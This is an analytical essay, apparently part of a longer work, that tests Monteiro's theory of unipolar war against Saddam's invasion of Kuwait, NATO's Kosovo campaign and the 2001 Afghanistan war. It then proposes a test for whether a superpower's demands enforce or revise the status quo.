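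Some ordinary American decisions added to Baghdad's suspicions. On 15 February, Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, aired an editorial in Arabic that listed Iraq among the countries still ruled by secret police, two months after a popular uprising had toppled Romania's dictator. Washington was also withholding $500 million in farm credits while officials argued about a bank fraud investigation, but Baghdad assumed that the delay was political. By the summer, Saddam had decided that Kuwait was overproducing oil as part of the same plot to weaken Iraq before an Israeli attack.

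Hal Brands and David Palkki had drawn similar conclusions from the captured records in *Conspiring Bastards* (2012), which found that the "green light" account needed revision. In a review of the article, Ibrahim Al-Marashi agrees that Saddam would never have trusted a signal from Glaspie, and thinks he was probably using their meeting to test the American reaction. He adds that joint exercises by American and Kuwaiti forces in 1989 had helped convince Saddam that Kuwait's rulers were conspiring against him.

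The Amman speech is good evidence for part of Monteiro's theory, because Saddam gave it five months before the invasion, so he can't have invented its argument to excuse a defeat. He was describing almost exactly what Monteiro calls extreme self-help. Iraq had no patron, and he didn't trust the remaining superpower to show restraint. American reassurance didn't help. Secretary of State James Baker told Aziz in October 1989 that the United States wasn't trying to weaken Iraq, and in April 1990 Glaspie told Iraqi officials that Washington was warning Israel not to attack. Internal documents show that the Bush administration did want better relations, but Saddam couldn't see them, and a government with hostile plans would have offered the same assurances.

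The new evidence fits Monteiro's claim about miscalculation less well. Chardell rejects the idea that Saddam counted on American tolerance, and the choice between the two plans supports Chardell's view. If Saddam had hoped Washington would let a small change pass, he should have preferred Plan A. He switched to Plan B because, according to Chardell, he thought holding all of Kuwait would give him more leverage to deter the United States and Israel.

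Chardell probably takes this too far, though. In February, Saddam predicted that the United States would be hostile, but he didn't say what it would do if Iraq seized Kuwait. He could have expected sanctions or air strikes without expecting half a million American troops. He later told his commanders that the war had confirmed his analysis, but he had an obvious reason to claim foresight. Chardell's account of that summer's decisions also relies partly on memoirs by Iraqi insiders. One of them, the intelligence officer Wafiq al-Samarrai, wrote that he had doubted the warnings of an Israeli strike and kept quiet for fear of reprisal. Some of Saddam's fear may therefore have come from having people around him who were afraid to correct him, rather than from the number of great powers.

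Saddam also had little to misread. Monteiro notes that American leaders did not know whether to intervene, and that the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, reportedly persuaded Bush to use force. If Bush had not yet decided, Saddam cannot have misjudged his decision. Saying that Saddam gambled on an undecided question and lost is a weaker claim than Monteiro's, but it is still consistent with his point that vague limits are dangerous.

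### Was it just the money?

Annexing Kuwait would have cancelled one of Iraq's debts, given it a better outlet to the Gulf and greatly enlarged its oil reserves. Saddam first set up a puppet government in Kuwait, but within a week he announced a merger with Iraq. If he had only been trying to break up a plot, he might have stopped at the puppet government.

But money alone doesn't explain the invasion well. Lawson, in *Rethinking the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait*, finds the operation out of proportion to Iraq's stated complaints and an inefficient way to change Kuwait's oil policy. Freij doubts that economic desperation drove it, because a regime that had crushed all organised opposition had little reason to fear unrest over living standards. Gregory Gause, a political scientist cited in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Devil Made Him Do It*, objects that the usual accounts of both of Saddam's wars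 don't explain their timing. Iraq attacked Iran in September 1980, after Iran's new leaders had encouraged Iraqis to revolt, rather than exploiting Iran's turmoil in the late 1970s. This suggests that Saddam went to war when he thought foreigners were undermining him at home.

But fear alone doesn't explain why Iraq invaded when it did. If Saddam expected a balance of power to return by 1995, the sensible course was to keep quiet for five years, but Iraq's debts left it without the money to wait. Bush's aides calculated that even in the best case Iraq's oil revenue would rise by only $1 billion in 1992. Suspicion also led Saddam to treat a neighbour's oil policy as an attack. Debt and suspicion together seem to explain the invasion better than either does alone, although this means that unipolarity was at most one of the causes.

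### The missing patron

Just after the war, Aziz complained that Iraq no longer had a patron. If it had still had Soviet backing, he said, "none of this would have happened". Monteiro quotes this as evidence that unipolarity made the war possible. Aziz had reason to blame someone else for the defeat, but his colleagues had said much the same before the war. In May 1990, Deputy Prime Minister Taha Yassin Ramadan declared that the time when Iraq could count on the Soviet Union was over.

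He was right. On 3 August, the Soviet foreign minister joined Baker in Moscow to condemn the invasion and call for a halt to arms deliveries to Iraq. The Soviet Union voted for sanctions and then, on 29 November, for Security Council Resolution 678, which it could have vetoed. The resolution authorised member states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. But Moscow sent no troops to the coalition, and Soviet diplomats kept looking for a settlement that would spare Iraq a ground war.

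Bush's order in November 1990 to send an armoured corps from Germany to the Gulf is stronger evidence than anything Aziz said. For four decades the corps's main job had been to help stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and it is hard to imagine an American president sending it away while that attack still seemed possible.

Even an undiminished Soviet Union might not have protected Iraq. Moscow suspended arms deliveries when Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and its friendship with Baghdad did not prevent Israel from destroying the Osirak reactor a year later. Soviet leaders might instead have stopped Saddam from invading Kuwait, to avoid a confrontation with Washington. Aziz's remark is true either way, since "this" could mean the American response or the invasion itself. Only the first meaning supports Monteiro's point that a superpower is more cautious when its opponent has a patron. The second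 is closer to the Cold War pattern in which superpowers restrained their clients.

Saddam had worried about patrons, but according to The New Zealand Herald, he later believed that France and Russia would prevent an American invasion.

### Why he didn't leave

By mid-January 1991, Saddam faced a UN deadline for withdrawal and an enormous coalition army. The coalition began bombing on 17 January and launched its ground attack on 24 February. Bush stopped the war about a hundred hours later, on 28 February. Withdrawing before the deadline would have saved much of Iraq's army and infrastructure.

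Saddam was capable of backing down. In mid-August 1990, he accepted Iran's terms for their shared border, which freed troops for the south but gave up what he had fought eight years to gain. He might have left Kuwait too if he had thought it would bring the same relief. But he believed the Americans were already trying to bring him down, and he told a Soviet visitor in October that his only alternative to the invasion had been collapse. American officials did little to change his mind. Bush publicly compared him to Hitler, and some of Bush's advisers feared an Iraqi withdrawal that would leave Saddam's army intact. As in other cases where threats fail, Saddam could take the threat seriously and still doubt that complying would end it.

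Saddam also thought he could survive the war. *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions* (Woods and Stout 2010) describes a briefing two days before Iraq attacked the Saudi town of Khafji on 29 January. Saddam told his commanders that the coalition was less determined than the Iranians had been and would collapse if Iraq challenged it. Coalition aircraft battered the attacking divisions, and Gulf ground forces retook the town within days. Saddam still called the battle a success and regretted only that he had not used his best troops.

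Saddam's idea of victory explains much of this. Woods and Stout find that he treated his own survival in power as proof that Iraq hadn't lost, and considered survival more glorious against a stronger enemy. A forced retreat could therefore suit him better than a voluntary one. After the war he boasted that his troops had fought 33 countries for a month and a half and were still in good spirits. Much of this evidence comes from meetings after the war, when his officers had learned to agree with him, but the Khafji briefing shows he already thought this way during the fighting.

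On 22 February, Iraq eventually accepted a Soviet plan to leave Kuwait within three weeks, after which the sanctions and other UN resolutions would lapse. Bush rejected the plan and gave Iraq until noon the next day to begin withdrawing and a week to finish. Layne's idea of a superpower that wants a visible victory would explain this refusal, but Bush had other reasons. The plan would have freed Iraq from paying compensation, and Iraqi troops were setting fire to Kuwait's oil wells during the negotiations. Iraq had also already had more than six months to leave on better terms.

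Bush left Saddam in power when he stopped the war. The UN had authorised force only to free Kuwait, several Arab partners would not have marched on Baghdad, and American officials worried that a shattered Iraq would leave Iran dominant in the Gulf. This fits Monteiro's definition of defensive dominance almost exactly, including the concern for the regional balance. But in mid-February Bush had gone beyond these limited aims by urging Iraqis to force Saddam to step aside. When Shia and Kurdish rebels tried in March, American forces stood by while the Iraqi army crushed the revolt in the south and drove much of the Kurdish population towards Turkey and Iran.

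### A decade of enforcement

American forces stayed in the region after the war restored Kuwait's border. In April 1991, the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq accepting the border, paying compensation and giving up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any nuclear weapons programme. Sanctions would stay in place until it complied. UN inspectors soon discovered that Iraq's nuclear work was much more advanced than foreign intelligence agencies had believed. American, British and French aircraft barred Iraqi planes from flying over northern Iraq from 1991 and over the south from 1992.

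American forces then bombed Iraq repeatedly. They struck in January 1993 over violations of the ceasefire terms and the southern no-fly zone, and in June over an alleged plot to kill George H. W. Bush. They struck again in September 1996 after Iraqi troops advanced into the Kurdish north. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed for four days after inspectors reported that Iraq was obstructing them, and for years afterwards their aircraft regularly exchanged fire with Iraqi air defences. Monteiro's count of war years includes none of this, so it understates how much force the United States used to defend this settlement.

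The defeat did not convince Saddam that Kuwait was out of reach. In October 1994, he had his son Qusay tell the leaders of the Republican Guard that Iraq would invade again. Woods and Stout report that some division commanders cautiously warned that they couldn't defeat the Americans. Saddam told them that they were thinking about numbers when this was a spiritual battle. Iraqi troops moved south, the United States rushed forces to the Gulf, and the Iraqis pulled back. Iraq formally recognised Kuwait and its border the next month.

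This episode counts against the view that Saddam simply misjudged American tolerance in 1990, because by 1994 he knew from experience that the United States would fight for Kuwait. He seems to have misjudged how badly Iraq would do in the fight. A clearer American warning wouldn't have corrected that mistake, and troops on the spot were more effective than a warning.

Ordinary Iraqis suffered much of the harm that followed. Sanctions cut the country off from most of its oil income until 1996, when Saddam's government finally accepted a UN scheme to exchange oil for food and medicine. The death toll from sanctions is disputed, partly because later researchers concluded that the government had manipulated the surveys behind the best-known estimates. The United States also kept thousands of troops in Saudi Arabia, and Osama bin Laden cited their presence as one of his main grievances when he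 called for war on America in 1996.

These policies preserved some of the order that existed on 1 August 1990 and changed the rest. Kuwait kept its independence, and a UN commission marked out its border. But Iraq ended up much weaker than before the invasion, as the Security Council intended, and the Kurds governed part of the north beyond Baghdad's control. The Gulf monarchies, most of which had kept American forces at a distance, now had them on their soil. Each change could be justified as defensive, since Iraq had just invaded a neighbour, but a government in Baghdad could reasonably conclude that it was living under a new order.

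Washington also changed its terms. In May 1991, Bush said that he didn't want sanctions lifted while Saddam remained in power. In 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected ending them once Iraq had complied on weapons, although the UN resolution offered relief from the ban on Iraqi exports on roughly that condition. Saddam therefore had little reason to prove that he had disarmed and some reason to leave his enemies unsure. During the war with Iran, he had told his inner circle that a special weapon could be worth more as a threat than in use. *The Saddam Tapes*, from Maclean's, cites this remark to show why his obstruction of inspectors didn't prove that he still had the weapons.

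In October 1998, Congress passed and President Clinton signed a law making it American policy to support efforts to remove Saddam's government. The United States had therefore declared its aim of replacing the Iraqi government several years before it turned to offensive dominance and invaded Iraq in 2003.

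## Kosovo 1999 and Afghanistan 2001: defending the status quo or changing it?

American policy on Iraq took about seven years to go from restoring Kuwait's border to calling for a new government in Baghdad. In the wars over Kosovo and Afghanistan, the question of defence or offence comes up much sooner. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia over the treatment of Kosovo, a province inside Yugoslavia's own borders. In 2001, the United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power within about two months of the first air strike. Monteiro used Kosovo as an example of defensive dominance and counted Afghanistan as part of a turn to offence.

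Both labels are open to dispute. Only two of the four wars on his list, Kuwait and Kosovo, fall in the period he calls defensive. If Kosovo was an offensive war, Kuwait is his only evidence that merely defending the status quo leads to war.

### A quarrel inside one border

Kosovo was a mostly Albanian province of Serbia, which together with Montenegro made up what remained of Yugoslavia. The Yugoslav constitution of 1974 had given the province its own assembly, courts and police, but Slobodan Milošević, then Serbia's leader, took most of this away in 1989. For much of the next decade, Kosovo's Albanians resisted peacefully and ran their own schools and clinics. By 1998, a guerrilla force called the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) was attacking Serbian police to win independence, and Serbian forces were shelling and burning villages in response. Roughly a quarter of a million people had fled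 their homes by that autumn.

Monteiro fits this into his theory by saying that Serbian leaders misjudged how much ethnic violence the United States would tolerate. But the Serbian crackdown didn't obviously alter any of the three parts of his status quo. The KLA was the party trying to move a border, so his definition, taken literally, puts Belgrade on the side of the territorial status quo.

The better argument for calling the Kosovo war defensive is that the violence could have spread. Refugees were crossing into Albania and Macedonia, and Macedonia was a new state with a large Albanian minority. Western governments had also let the war in Bosnia go on for more than three years before they helped end it in 1995. A superpower that guards a region's borders has a reason to stop a civil war before it spreads across them.

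NATO's threats worked for a while. In October 1998, it authorised air strikes, and Milošević agreed to withdraw some of his forces and admit unarmed international monitors. KLA fighters then moved into much of the ground the Serbs had left, and Serbian forces returned over the winter. Hashim Thaçi, a KLA leader, later acknowledged that the guerrillas had known their attacks would bring reprisals against civilians. The KLA couldn't defeat the Yugoslav army itself, so NATO's air force was its best hope, and it had seen what kind of violence brought NATO into Bosnia. It had no guarantee from anyone, whereas critics of American guarantees usually worry that a protected ally will pick fights.

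In January 1999, Serbian forces killed about 45 Albanians in the village of Račak. The Contact Group, made up of the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia, then summoned both sides to a château in Rambouillet, outside Paris.

### What the Rambouillet draft asked for

The draft agreement would have given Kosovo its own assembly, president, courts and police, and left defence, foreign policy and the currency to Yugoslavia. The KLA would have given up its weapons. Almost all Yugoslav soldiers and Serbian police would have left, apart from a border guard, and a NATO-led force would have taken over security. After three years, an international meeting would have decided how to reach a final settlement, partly on the basis of "the will of the people".

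Most Kosovo Albanians clearly wanted independence, but the draft agreement didn't promise a referendum on it, so their delegation signed reluctantly on 18 March. The Yugoslav delegation refused to sign.

Belgrade's main stated objection was to foreign troops. Its delegates had accepted much of the principle of self-government in February but reopened large parts of the text in March. On 23 March, the Serbian parliament rejected a NATO force but offered to discuss another kind of international presence. Milošević had risen to power in the late 1980s as the defender of Kosovo's Serbs, and he might have lost power if he had handed the province over. He also could not be sure that the demands would end with Kosovo. Four of the six Yugoslav republics had left since 1991, and Montenegro's government was distancing itself from him.

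Much of the later argument has been about an annex on the legal status of the NATO force, which gave NATO personnel free passage through all of Yugoslavia and immunity from its courts. Henry Kissinger called the Rambouillet text a provocation and an excuse to start bombing. Its defenders reply that the annex's wording followed NATO's agreements for its peacekeepers in Bosnia, and that the Yugoslav delegation made little of the annex during the talks. Both sides may have a point, since a clause that may seem routine to a government that has invited peacekeepers in could look like permission for an occupation to one facing air strikes.

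NATO governments could have explored the parliament's offer of a different force, though they had a serious reason not to. Lightly armed UN peacekeepers had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995, and unarmed monitors had just failed in Kosovo. But if only a NATO force could make autonomy safe, NATO couldn't restore autonomy without also taking control of the province from Belgrade.

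### The bombing and the bet on Russia

The bombing began on 24 March, and both sides expected it to be short. Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said that evening that she didn't foresee a long operation. Milošević had seen American and British aircraft stop bombing Iraq after four days the previous December. He didn't give in, and his forces drove more than 800,000 Albanians out of Kosovo. NATO had to widen its targets from air defences and army units to include bridges, power stations and government buildings. It lost nobody in combat, but its bombs killed about 500 civilians by Human Rights Watch's count.

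Monteiro writes that NATO offered Serbia a compromise in early June, after nine weeks of bombing. The offer came on 2 June, after ten weeks, and the bombing continued until 10 June, for a total of 78 days by NATO's count, or just over eleven weeks. He also dates the Rambouillet conference to March, although it opened on 6 February. Neither error affects his argument.

Latawski and Smith argue that the NATO attacks were not a "war" at all. Kosovo is on the Correlates of War list that Monteiro uses, and dropping it would remove a quarter of his unipolar sample.

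According to Monteiro, who draws on a 2000 study of Serbian strategy by Barry Posen, Belgrade was partly playing for time, hoping that Russia would press NATO to stop. Russia did try at first. Its prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, was flying to Washington when he learned that the bombing was about to start, and he turned back over the Atlantic. Moscow suspended its cooperation with NATO. On 26 March, it asked the UN Security Council to demand a halt, but only China and Namibia voted with it.

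In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, T. V. Paul treats this period as a case of attempted "soft balancing", the use of diplomacy, institutions and economic pressure to constrain a stronger state without arming against it or forming an alliance. The attempt did little to help Yugoslavia. Russia sent it neither troops nor the modern air-defence missiles that might have inflicted serious losses on NATO's bombers.

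Russia was also in a weak position. It had defaulted on its debts in August 1998 and wanted new International Monetary Fund loans. In April, President Boris Yeltsin put Viktor Chernomyrdin, a former prime minister who was keener on a deal than Primakov, in charge of the negotiations. On 6 May, Russia and the G7 countries agreed on a plan that, in Monteiro's summary, combined UN peacekeepers with a guarantee of Yugoslavia's territorial integrity. When Belgrade still refused, Moscow began to press it to accept. On 2 June, Chernomyrdin and President Martti Ahtisaari of Finland brought the final terms to Belgrade. Milošević reportedly asked whether he could change them, and Ahtisaari said no. The Yugoslav government accepted the next day.

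Monteiro concludes that Russian support failed to prevent the intervention and that Russian pressure then helped NATO get its way. This is good evidence for his claim that a major power won't run large risks to protect a weak state. An episode after the settlement also supports his point about how far a major power can reach. On 12 June, about 200 Russian soldiers drove from Bosnia to Kosovo and occupied the airport at Pristina before NATO troops arrived. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria refused to let Russia fly reinforcements through their airspace, which left the soldiers stranded.

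The comparison with the Cold War is less straightforward for Yugoslavia than for Iraq. Yugoslavia stopped being a Soviet client in 1948, when Tito broke with Stalin, and afterwards it belonged to neither bloc. Much of its safety came from the rivalry between them. Washington wanted to keep it out of Soviet control and sent it arms and money in the 1950s. Yugoslavia therefore had no patron to lose when the Soviet Union collapsed, but it stopped being valuable to the United States. Unipolarity probably did make Belgrade easier to attack, though in a somewhat different way from the one Monteiro describes.

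Milošević had other reasons to settle besides Moscow's pressure. In a 2001 RAND Corporation study, Stephen Hosmer concluded that Milošević gave in mainly because he expected much heavier bombing if he refused. NATO governments had also begun to discuss a ground invasion more seriously. These explanations are compatible, because once the Russian envoy sat beside Ahtisaari and endorsed the terms, Milošević could see that nobody would stop the heavier bombing.

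### What the war restored and what it changed

Security Council Resolution 1244, adopted on 10 June, put the settlement into effect. The table compares it with earlier and later arrangements.

| | 1974–89 | Early 1998 | Rambouillet draft | June 1999 settlement | Since February 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran Kosovo | An autonomous provincial government | Belgrade | An elected Kosovo government | A UN administration, preparing for self-government | Kosovo's own government, under international supervision until 2012 |
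| Yugoslav or Serbian forces | Present | Present in large numbers | A border guard, and some police for a transition | All to leave, with a few hundred allowed back later | None |
| Foreign troops | None | None | NATO-led, with access to all of Yugoslavia | NATO-led under a UN mandate, in Kosovo only | NATO-led |
| Legal status | Province of Serbia within Yugoslavia | The same | The same, with a meeting on final status after three years | The same, with final status left open and no deadline | Independent in the view of the United States and most EU states, but not of Serbia or Russia |

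Belgrade got some better terms by fighting. The resolution dropped NATO's right of passage through the rest of Yugoslavia and the three-year deadline, and it gave the UN a formal role. But Yugoslavia had to withdraw even the troops that the Rambouillet draft would have let it keep on the border. The resolution allowed some soldiers and police to return, but very few did. Yugoslavia had also lost many of its bridges and factories.

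How much the settlement restored depends on the starting date. It restored little of the situation in early 1998 beyond returning the refugees, though it did bring back self-government of a sort, which Kosovo had before 1989. Serbia cut back Kosovo's autonomy in March 1989, and Monteiro places the end of the Cold War in that autumn, so Kosovo was already under Belgrade's control when his unipolar period began. To call the return of autonomy a defence of the status quo, he would have to count an arrangement that had ended before the United States became a unipole.

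In the 2011 article, Monteiro presented Kosovo as a result of defensive dominance, and in the 2013 prospectus for his book he grouped it with the Gulf War under the same strategy. But Jeffrey Taliaferro, reviewing the finished book in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, says that Monteiro uses Kosovo and Iraq to illustrate offensive dominance and treats American strategy in Europe as offensive from 1991 to 2000. In the published summary of the relevant chapter, *Conflict in the Post–Cold War Era*, Monteiro (2014) lists all four wars and says that Washington followed "defensive or offensive dominance", but doesn't match wars to strategies. The evidence that he changed his mind is therefore Taliaferro's account.

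If he did, the new label seems better. Taliaferro connects the war with two other American policies of the 1990s, preserving NATO and extending it eastward. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined on 12 March 1999, twelve days before the bombing began. Former members of a Soviet alliance had now joined an American-led one. Under Monteiro's definition, that is a change of alignment in the unipole's favour, even though they had asked to join and no force was used. After the war, the United States built a large base in Kosovo.

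Some observers at the time thought the Kosovo war was changing the international order. Coral Bell's "American Ascendancy", published in *The National Interest* in 1999, argued that NATO had forcefully asserted a Western norm with "explosive potentialities" for many other sovereign states. An essay published by CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, calls the bombing a demonstration of American primacy and says Russia showed the first signs of refusing to accept that primacy in the same weeks. Governments with restive provinces, such as Russia's and China's, had an obvious reason to dislike the precedent.

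Kosovo declared independence on 17 February 2008, and the United States recognised it the next day. In 1999 American officials had said they opposed independence, and the settlement had reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity. The recognition is not proof of what Washington wanted in 1999, because a lot happened in between, including Milošević's fall in 2000 and the failure of long talks between Belgrade and the Albanians. But it does bear on how far a weak state can trust a superpower's terms. Belgrade accepted a settlement that kept Kosovo legally inside its borders, and less than nine years later the strongest party to that settlement recognised Kosovo as a separate country.

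Reclassifying Kosovo as offensive dominance wouldn't refute Monteiro's wider theory, because he expects wars with recalcitrant minor powers under both defensive and offensive dominance. But it would weaken his more surprising claim, that defending the status quo also leads to war. Without Kosovo, the rate of new wars in his defensive period falls from 18 percent a year to 9, and a rate based on one war is weak evidence.

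### Kargil as a side effect

Monteiro uses the Kargil War between India and Pakistan as his example of other states fighting while the unipole is busy. He concedes that Pakistan's plans predated the Kosovo War by years, but says that Pakistan began carrying them out only after that war had started.

Local conditions explain the timing at least as well. Indian troops normally left many of their highest posts in winter and came back in spring, so Pakistani soldiers had a few months to occupy the heights unopposed. Many accounts put the first crossings weeks before NATO began bombing. Both countries had also tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and some Pakistani commanders may have thought that India would no longer dare to retaliate on a large scale. To show that Kosovo mattered, a historian would need evidence that those commanders had considered what American forces were doing in Europe.

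Kargil may be more useful as a case of the United States defending a status quo without fighting. Washington told Pakistan to respect the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, and refused to reward the incursion with concessions. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif agreed on 4 July to withdraw. India's army had already retaken several important peaks by then, so American diplomacy was only part of the reason the line didn't move.

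### The demands on the Taliban

Afghanistan's government had not tried to move a border or build a nuclear weapon when the United States attacked it. The Taliban, an Islamist movement, had controlled most of the country since 1996 and were hosting Osama bin Laden's organisation, al-Qaeda. In August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan and indicted bin Laden in a New York court.

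In October 1999, the UN Security Council demanded in Resolution 1267 that the Taliban surrender bin Laden to a country where he could face trial. When they didn't, the Council froze their funds abroad and banned most foreign flights by their aircraft. In Resolution 1333, passed in December 2000, it added an arms embargo and told the Taliban to close the training camps. Russia co-sponsored that resolution with the United States, so the Taliban had no prospect of Russian protection.

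The Taliban offered instead to try bin Laden themselves if Washington sent evidence, or to refer his case to a panel of Islamic scholars. An Afghan court cleared him in November 1998. Prince Turki al-Faisal, then head of Saudi intelligence, later said that the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, had agreed in mid-1998 to hand bin Laden over but changed his mind after the missile strikes. If his account is accurate, the strikes meant to punish al-Qaeda made the Taliban less willing to give up bin Laden.

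The Taliban had other reasons to refuse. Omar claimed authority as a religious ruler, and handing over a Muslim guest to the Americans would have damaged that claim. Al-Qaeda's fighters were also helping the Taliban fight a civil war against the Northern Alliance, the armed groups that still held part of the north.

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. On 20 September, President George W. Bush told the Taliban to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, close the camps and let Americans inspect them, and said the demands were not negotiable. That same day, a council of Afghan clerics recommended that bin Laden leave voluntarily, but he did not. The Taliban's ambassador in Pakistan, Abdul Salam Zaeef, again asked for evidence. He later wrote that Omar had thought there was less than a ten percent chance that the United States would go beyond threats.

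The bombing began on 7 October. A week later, a senior Taliban official offered to discuss sending bin Laden to a third country if the bombing stopped and Washington provided evidence. Bush refused. The Taliban had spent three years making offers that led nowhere, so his doubt was understandable, but he had little to lose by asking which country they had in mind. Kabul fell on 13 November, and the Taliban gave up Kandahar, their last stronghold, on 7 December.

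### Retaliation or revision?

Monteiro counts the invasion of Afghanistan as a turn to offensive dominance. But when he explains that turn in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, he mainly uses Iraq as his example and says little about how the United States decided to attack Afghanistan.

On the opposing view, the war began as a response to an attack. The Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence on 12 September, and NATO invoked its mutual-defence clause for the first time. Russia accepted American use of bases in Central Asia, which it would hardly have done if it had seen the campaign as a grab for territory. Monteiro's own typology also makes the war hard to classify, because even isolationism, the most withdrawn strategy on his list, allows force to protect the unipole's own territory. Almost any American government would have used force in October 2001, whatever it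 thought about the world's borders and alliances.

The United States' reason for going to war in Afghanistan fits Monteiro's definition of offence poorly, but its policy after winning fits well. Bush's demands of 20 September would have left the Taliban in office, and in October American officials were still debating how far to go in bringing the regime down. In December, a conference in Bonn chose a new Afghan leader, Hamid Karzai, and set out a path to a new constitution. American troops stayed to protect the government that followed, and by 2011 there were about 100,000 of them. This later policy fits the definition because replacing a hostile government with a friendly one changes a country's alignment in the unipole's favour.

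The revision didn't last. The United States withdrew in August 2021, and the Taliban took Kabul before the last American soldiers had left.

### Does the theory explain the Taliban?

In *Article Review*, Wohlforth (2012) thought that the two wars against Iraq looked consistent with Monteiro's argument at first glance, but he found it hard to connect that argument to what the Taliban, al-Qaeda and the Bush White House did. He also asked for more evidence about Kosovo.

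The doubt seems justified, because a state in extreme self-help should be trying to arm itself against the unipole or testing small changes to the status quo, and the Taliban were mostly busy with a civil war. They also had a patron of sorts in Pakistan, which supplied them with money, fuel and advisers. Pakistan had nuclear weapons, which made it a major power by Monteiro's definition. It publicly dropped the Taliban within days of 11 September, under heavy American pressure. Milošević had lost his patron's support too, so this part of the theory holds up. But the Taliban decided to keep bin Laden before they lost Pakistani support, and their decision had more to do with religion and the civil war than with fear of an American attack.

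Zaeef's recollection suggests that Omar misjudged what Washington would tolerate, as Monteiro would expect. But Omar had some evidence for his guess. The United States had answered the embassy bombings with a single night of missile strikes, and it hadn't retaliated at all after al-Qaeda killed 17 American sailors on the USS *Cole* in October 2000.

Al-Qaeda is the bigger problem for the theory. Taliaferro asked whether terrorist networks with safe havens in failed states count as minor powers. Monteiro replied in the roundtable that they count only if they capture a state, and otherwise fall outside his theory. Al-Qaeda never governed Afghanistan, so the theory covers the government that the United States overthrew but not the organisation that had attacked the United States.

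Defensive dominance is still linked to the war in Afghanistan, in a way that Monteiro's theory doesn't include. By keeping troops in Saudi Arabia to contain Iraq, the United States gave al-Qaeda, a private organisation, a grievance it could use to recruit. Bin Laden had other grievances and might have attacked without this one. But a superpower that considers only hostile governments when it estimates the risks of stationing troops abroad will overlook people like him.

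### The long insurgency

Wohlforth also asked how a theory about states' incentives could explain years of fighting between governments and insurgents. A theory that explains only the invasions would leave most of the costs of these wars unexplained.

He had suggested comparing similar conflicts from different international systems, and two such conflicts took place in Afghanistan. The Soviet Union fought insurgents there from 1979 to 1989, while the United States and Saudi Arabia supplied the insurgents with money and weapons, including American Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from 1986. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died in just over nine years, compared with roughly 2,400 American service members in twenty years. The Americans' enemies had sanctuaries in Pakistan and some outside money, but nobody gave them large numbers of modern anti-aircraft missiles.

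The comparison is rough because American troops had better body armour and medical care, and for most of the war they were fewer than the Soviet troops had been. But if some of the difference came from the lack of a rival superpower, unipolarity helps to explain why Washington could go on fighting for so long. Low casualties gave American voters less reason to demand an end to a war that wasn't succeeding. This resembles Monteiro's argument that having no rival makes wars easier for the unipole to bear, but applies it to how long a war lasts instead of why it starts. The argument doesn't explain why the insurgents fought, or why so many Afghans distrusted the government in Kabul.

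### A test for enforcement

A single label for a whole war is often too crude, because a superpower can begin by enforcing the status quo and later revise it. Demands and peace terms are easier to classify than whole wars, if the date of the status quo is set first. The most sensible date is the day before the act that the superpower gives as its reason for fighting. For Kosovo, that is late February 1998, just before the first large Serbian assault on the KLA, and for Afghanistan it is 10 September 2001.

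The next step is to ask whether the other government could have met the superpower's last demand before the war and still kept the territory, alignment and office it held on that date. If so, the superpower was enforcing the status quo, but if the government would have had to give up any of the three, the superpower was demanding a change, however good its reasons.

Iraq could have left Kuwait in January 1991 and kept all three, so the Gulf War began as enforcement. The Rambouillet draft fails the test because Belgrade would have lost practical control of a province. If the status quo is dated to before March 1989, when Serbia curtailed Kosovo's autonomy, restoring that autonomy would count as restoration, but the draft would still fail because it also called for NATO troops, and Kosovo had none in 1988. The demands on the Taliban pass only narrowly, because obeying them would have hurt Omar's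 standing and might have split his movement. Bush's final ultimatum to Iraq in March 2003 fails outright because it gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave the country.

The peace terms should be judged the same way. A superpower that takes more after winning than it asked for before the war has begun to change the status quo, even if it started by enforcing it. The United States did this in Afghanistan when it set out to build a new government. An enforcer can fairly demand some extra safeguards, such as inspections or a demilitarised strip, from a government that has just attacked someone. Those safeguards should have an end date or a condition that the defeated government can meet while staying in power, because otherwise almost any change could pass as a precaution.

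This test ignores motives, which is mostly an advantage because governments write down their demands but often disguise their reasons. Uncomfortably, it puts Kosovo in the same category as the invasion of Iraq, although NATO was trying to stop mass violence against civilians. But calling a war a revision doesn't settle whether it was justified, and some arrangements may deserve to be changed by force.

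By this test, two of the four wars, Kuwait and Afghanistan, began as enforcement. Monteiro also classified two wars as defensive in his 2011 article, but they were Kuwait and Kosovo. Replacing Kosovo with Afghanistan does little to support his theory, because the war in Afghanistan didn't start in either of the ways it describes.

The test also applies to demands that don't involve war. A demand that a weak state stop building a nuclear weapon counts as enforcement, because its government could comply without losing territory, changing its alignment or leaving office. The government would still have to trust the superpower to leave it alone afterwards, and Serbia's experience with the 1999 settlement gives it reason to doubt that.

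## North Korea, Libya and Iran: does enforcement stop weak states from arming?

In Monteiro's theory, demanding that a weak state stop building a nuclear weapon is a likely cause of war. Four governments at odds with the United States already had nuclear programmes when the Cold War ended. War and inspections ended Iraq's programme, but the United States didn't believe it was gone and invaded in 2003. North Korea agreed to a freeze that later collapsed, and then built the bomb. Libya disarmed in 2003, and less than eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. Iran accepted limits in 2015, the United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and the two countries have been at war since February 2026.

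### Why neither side gives way

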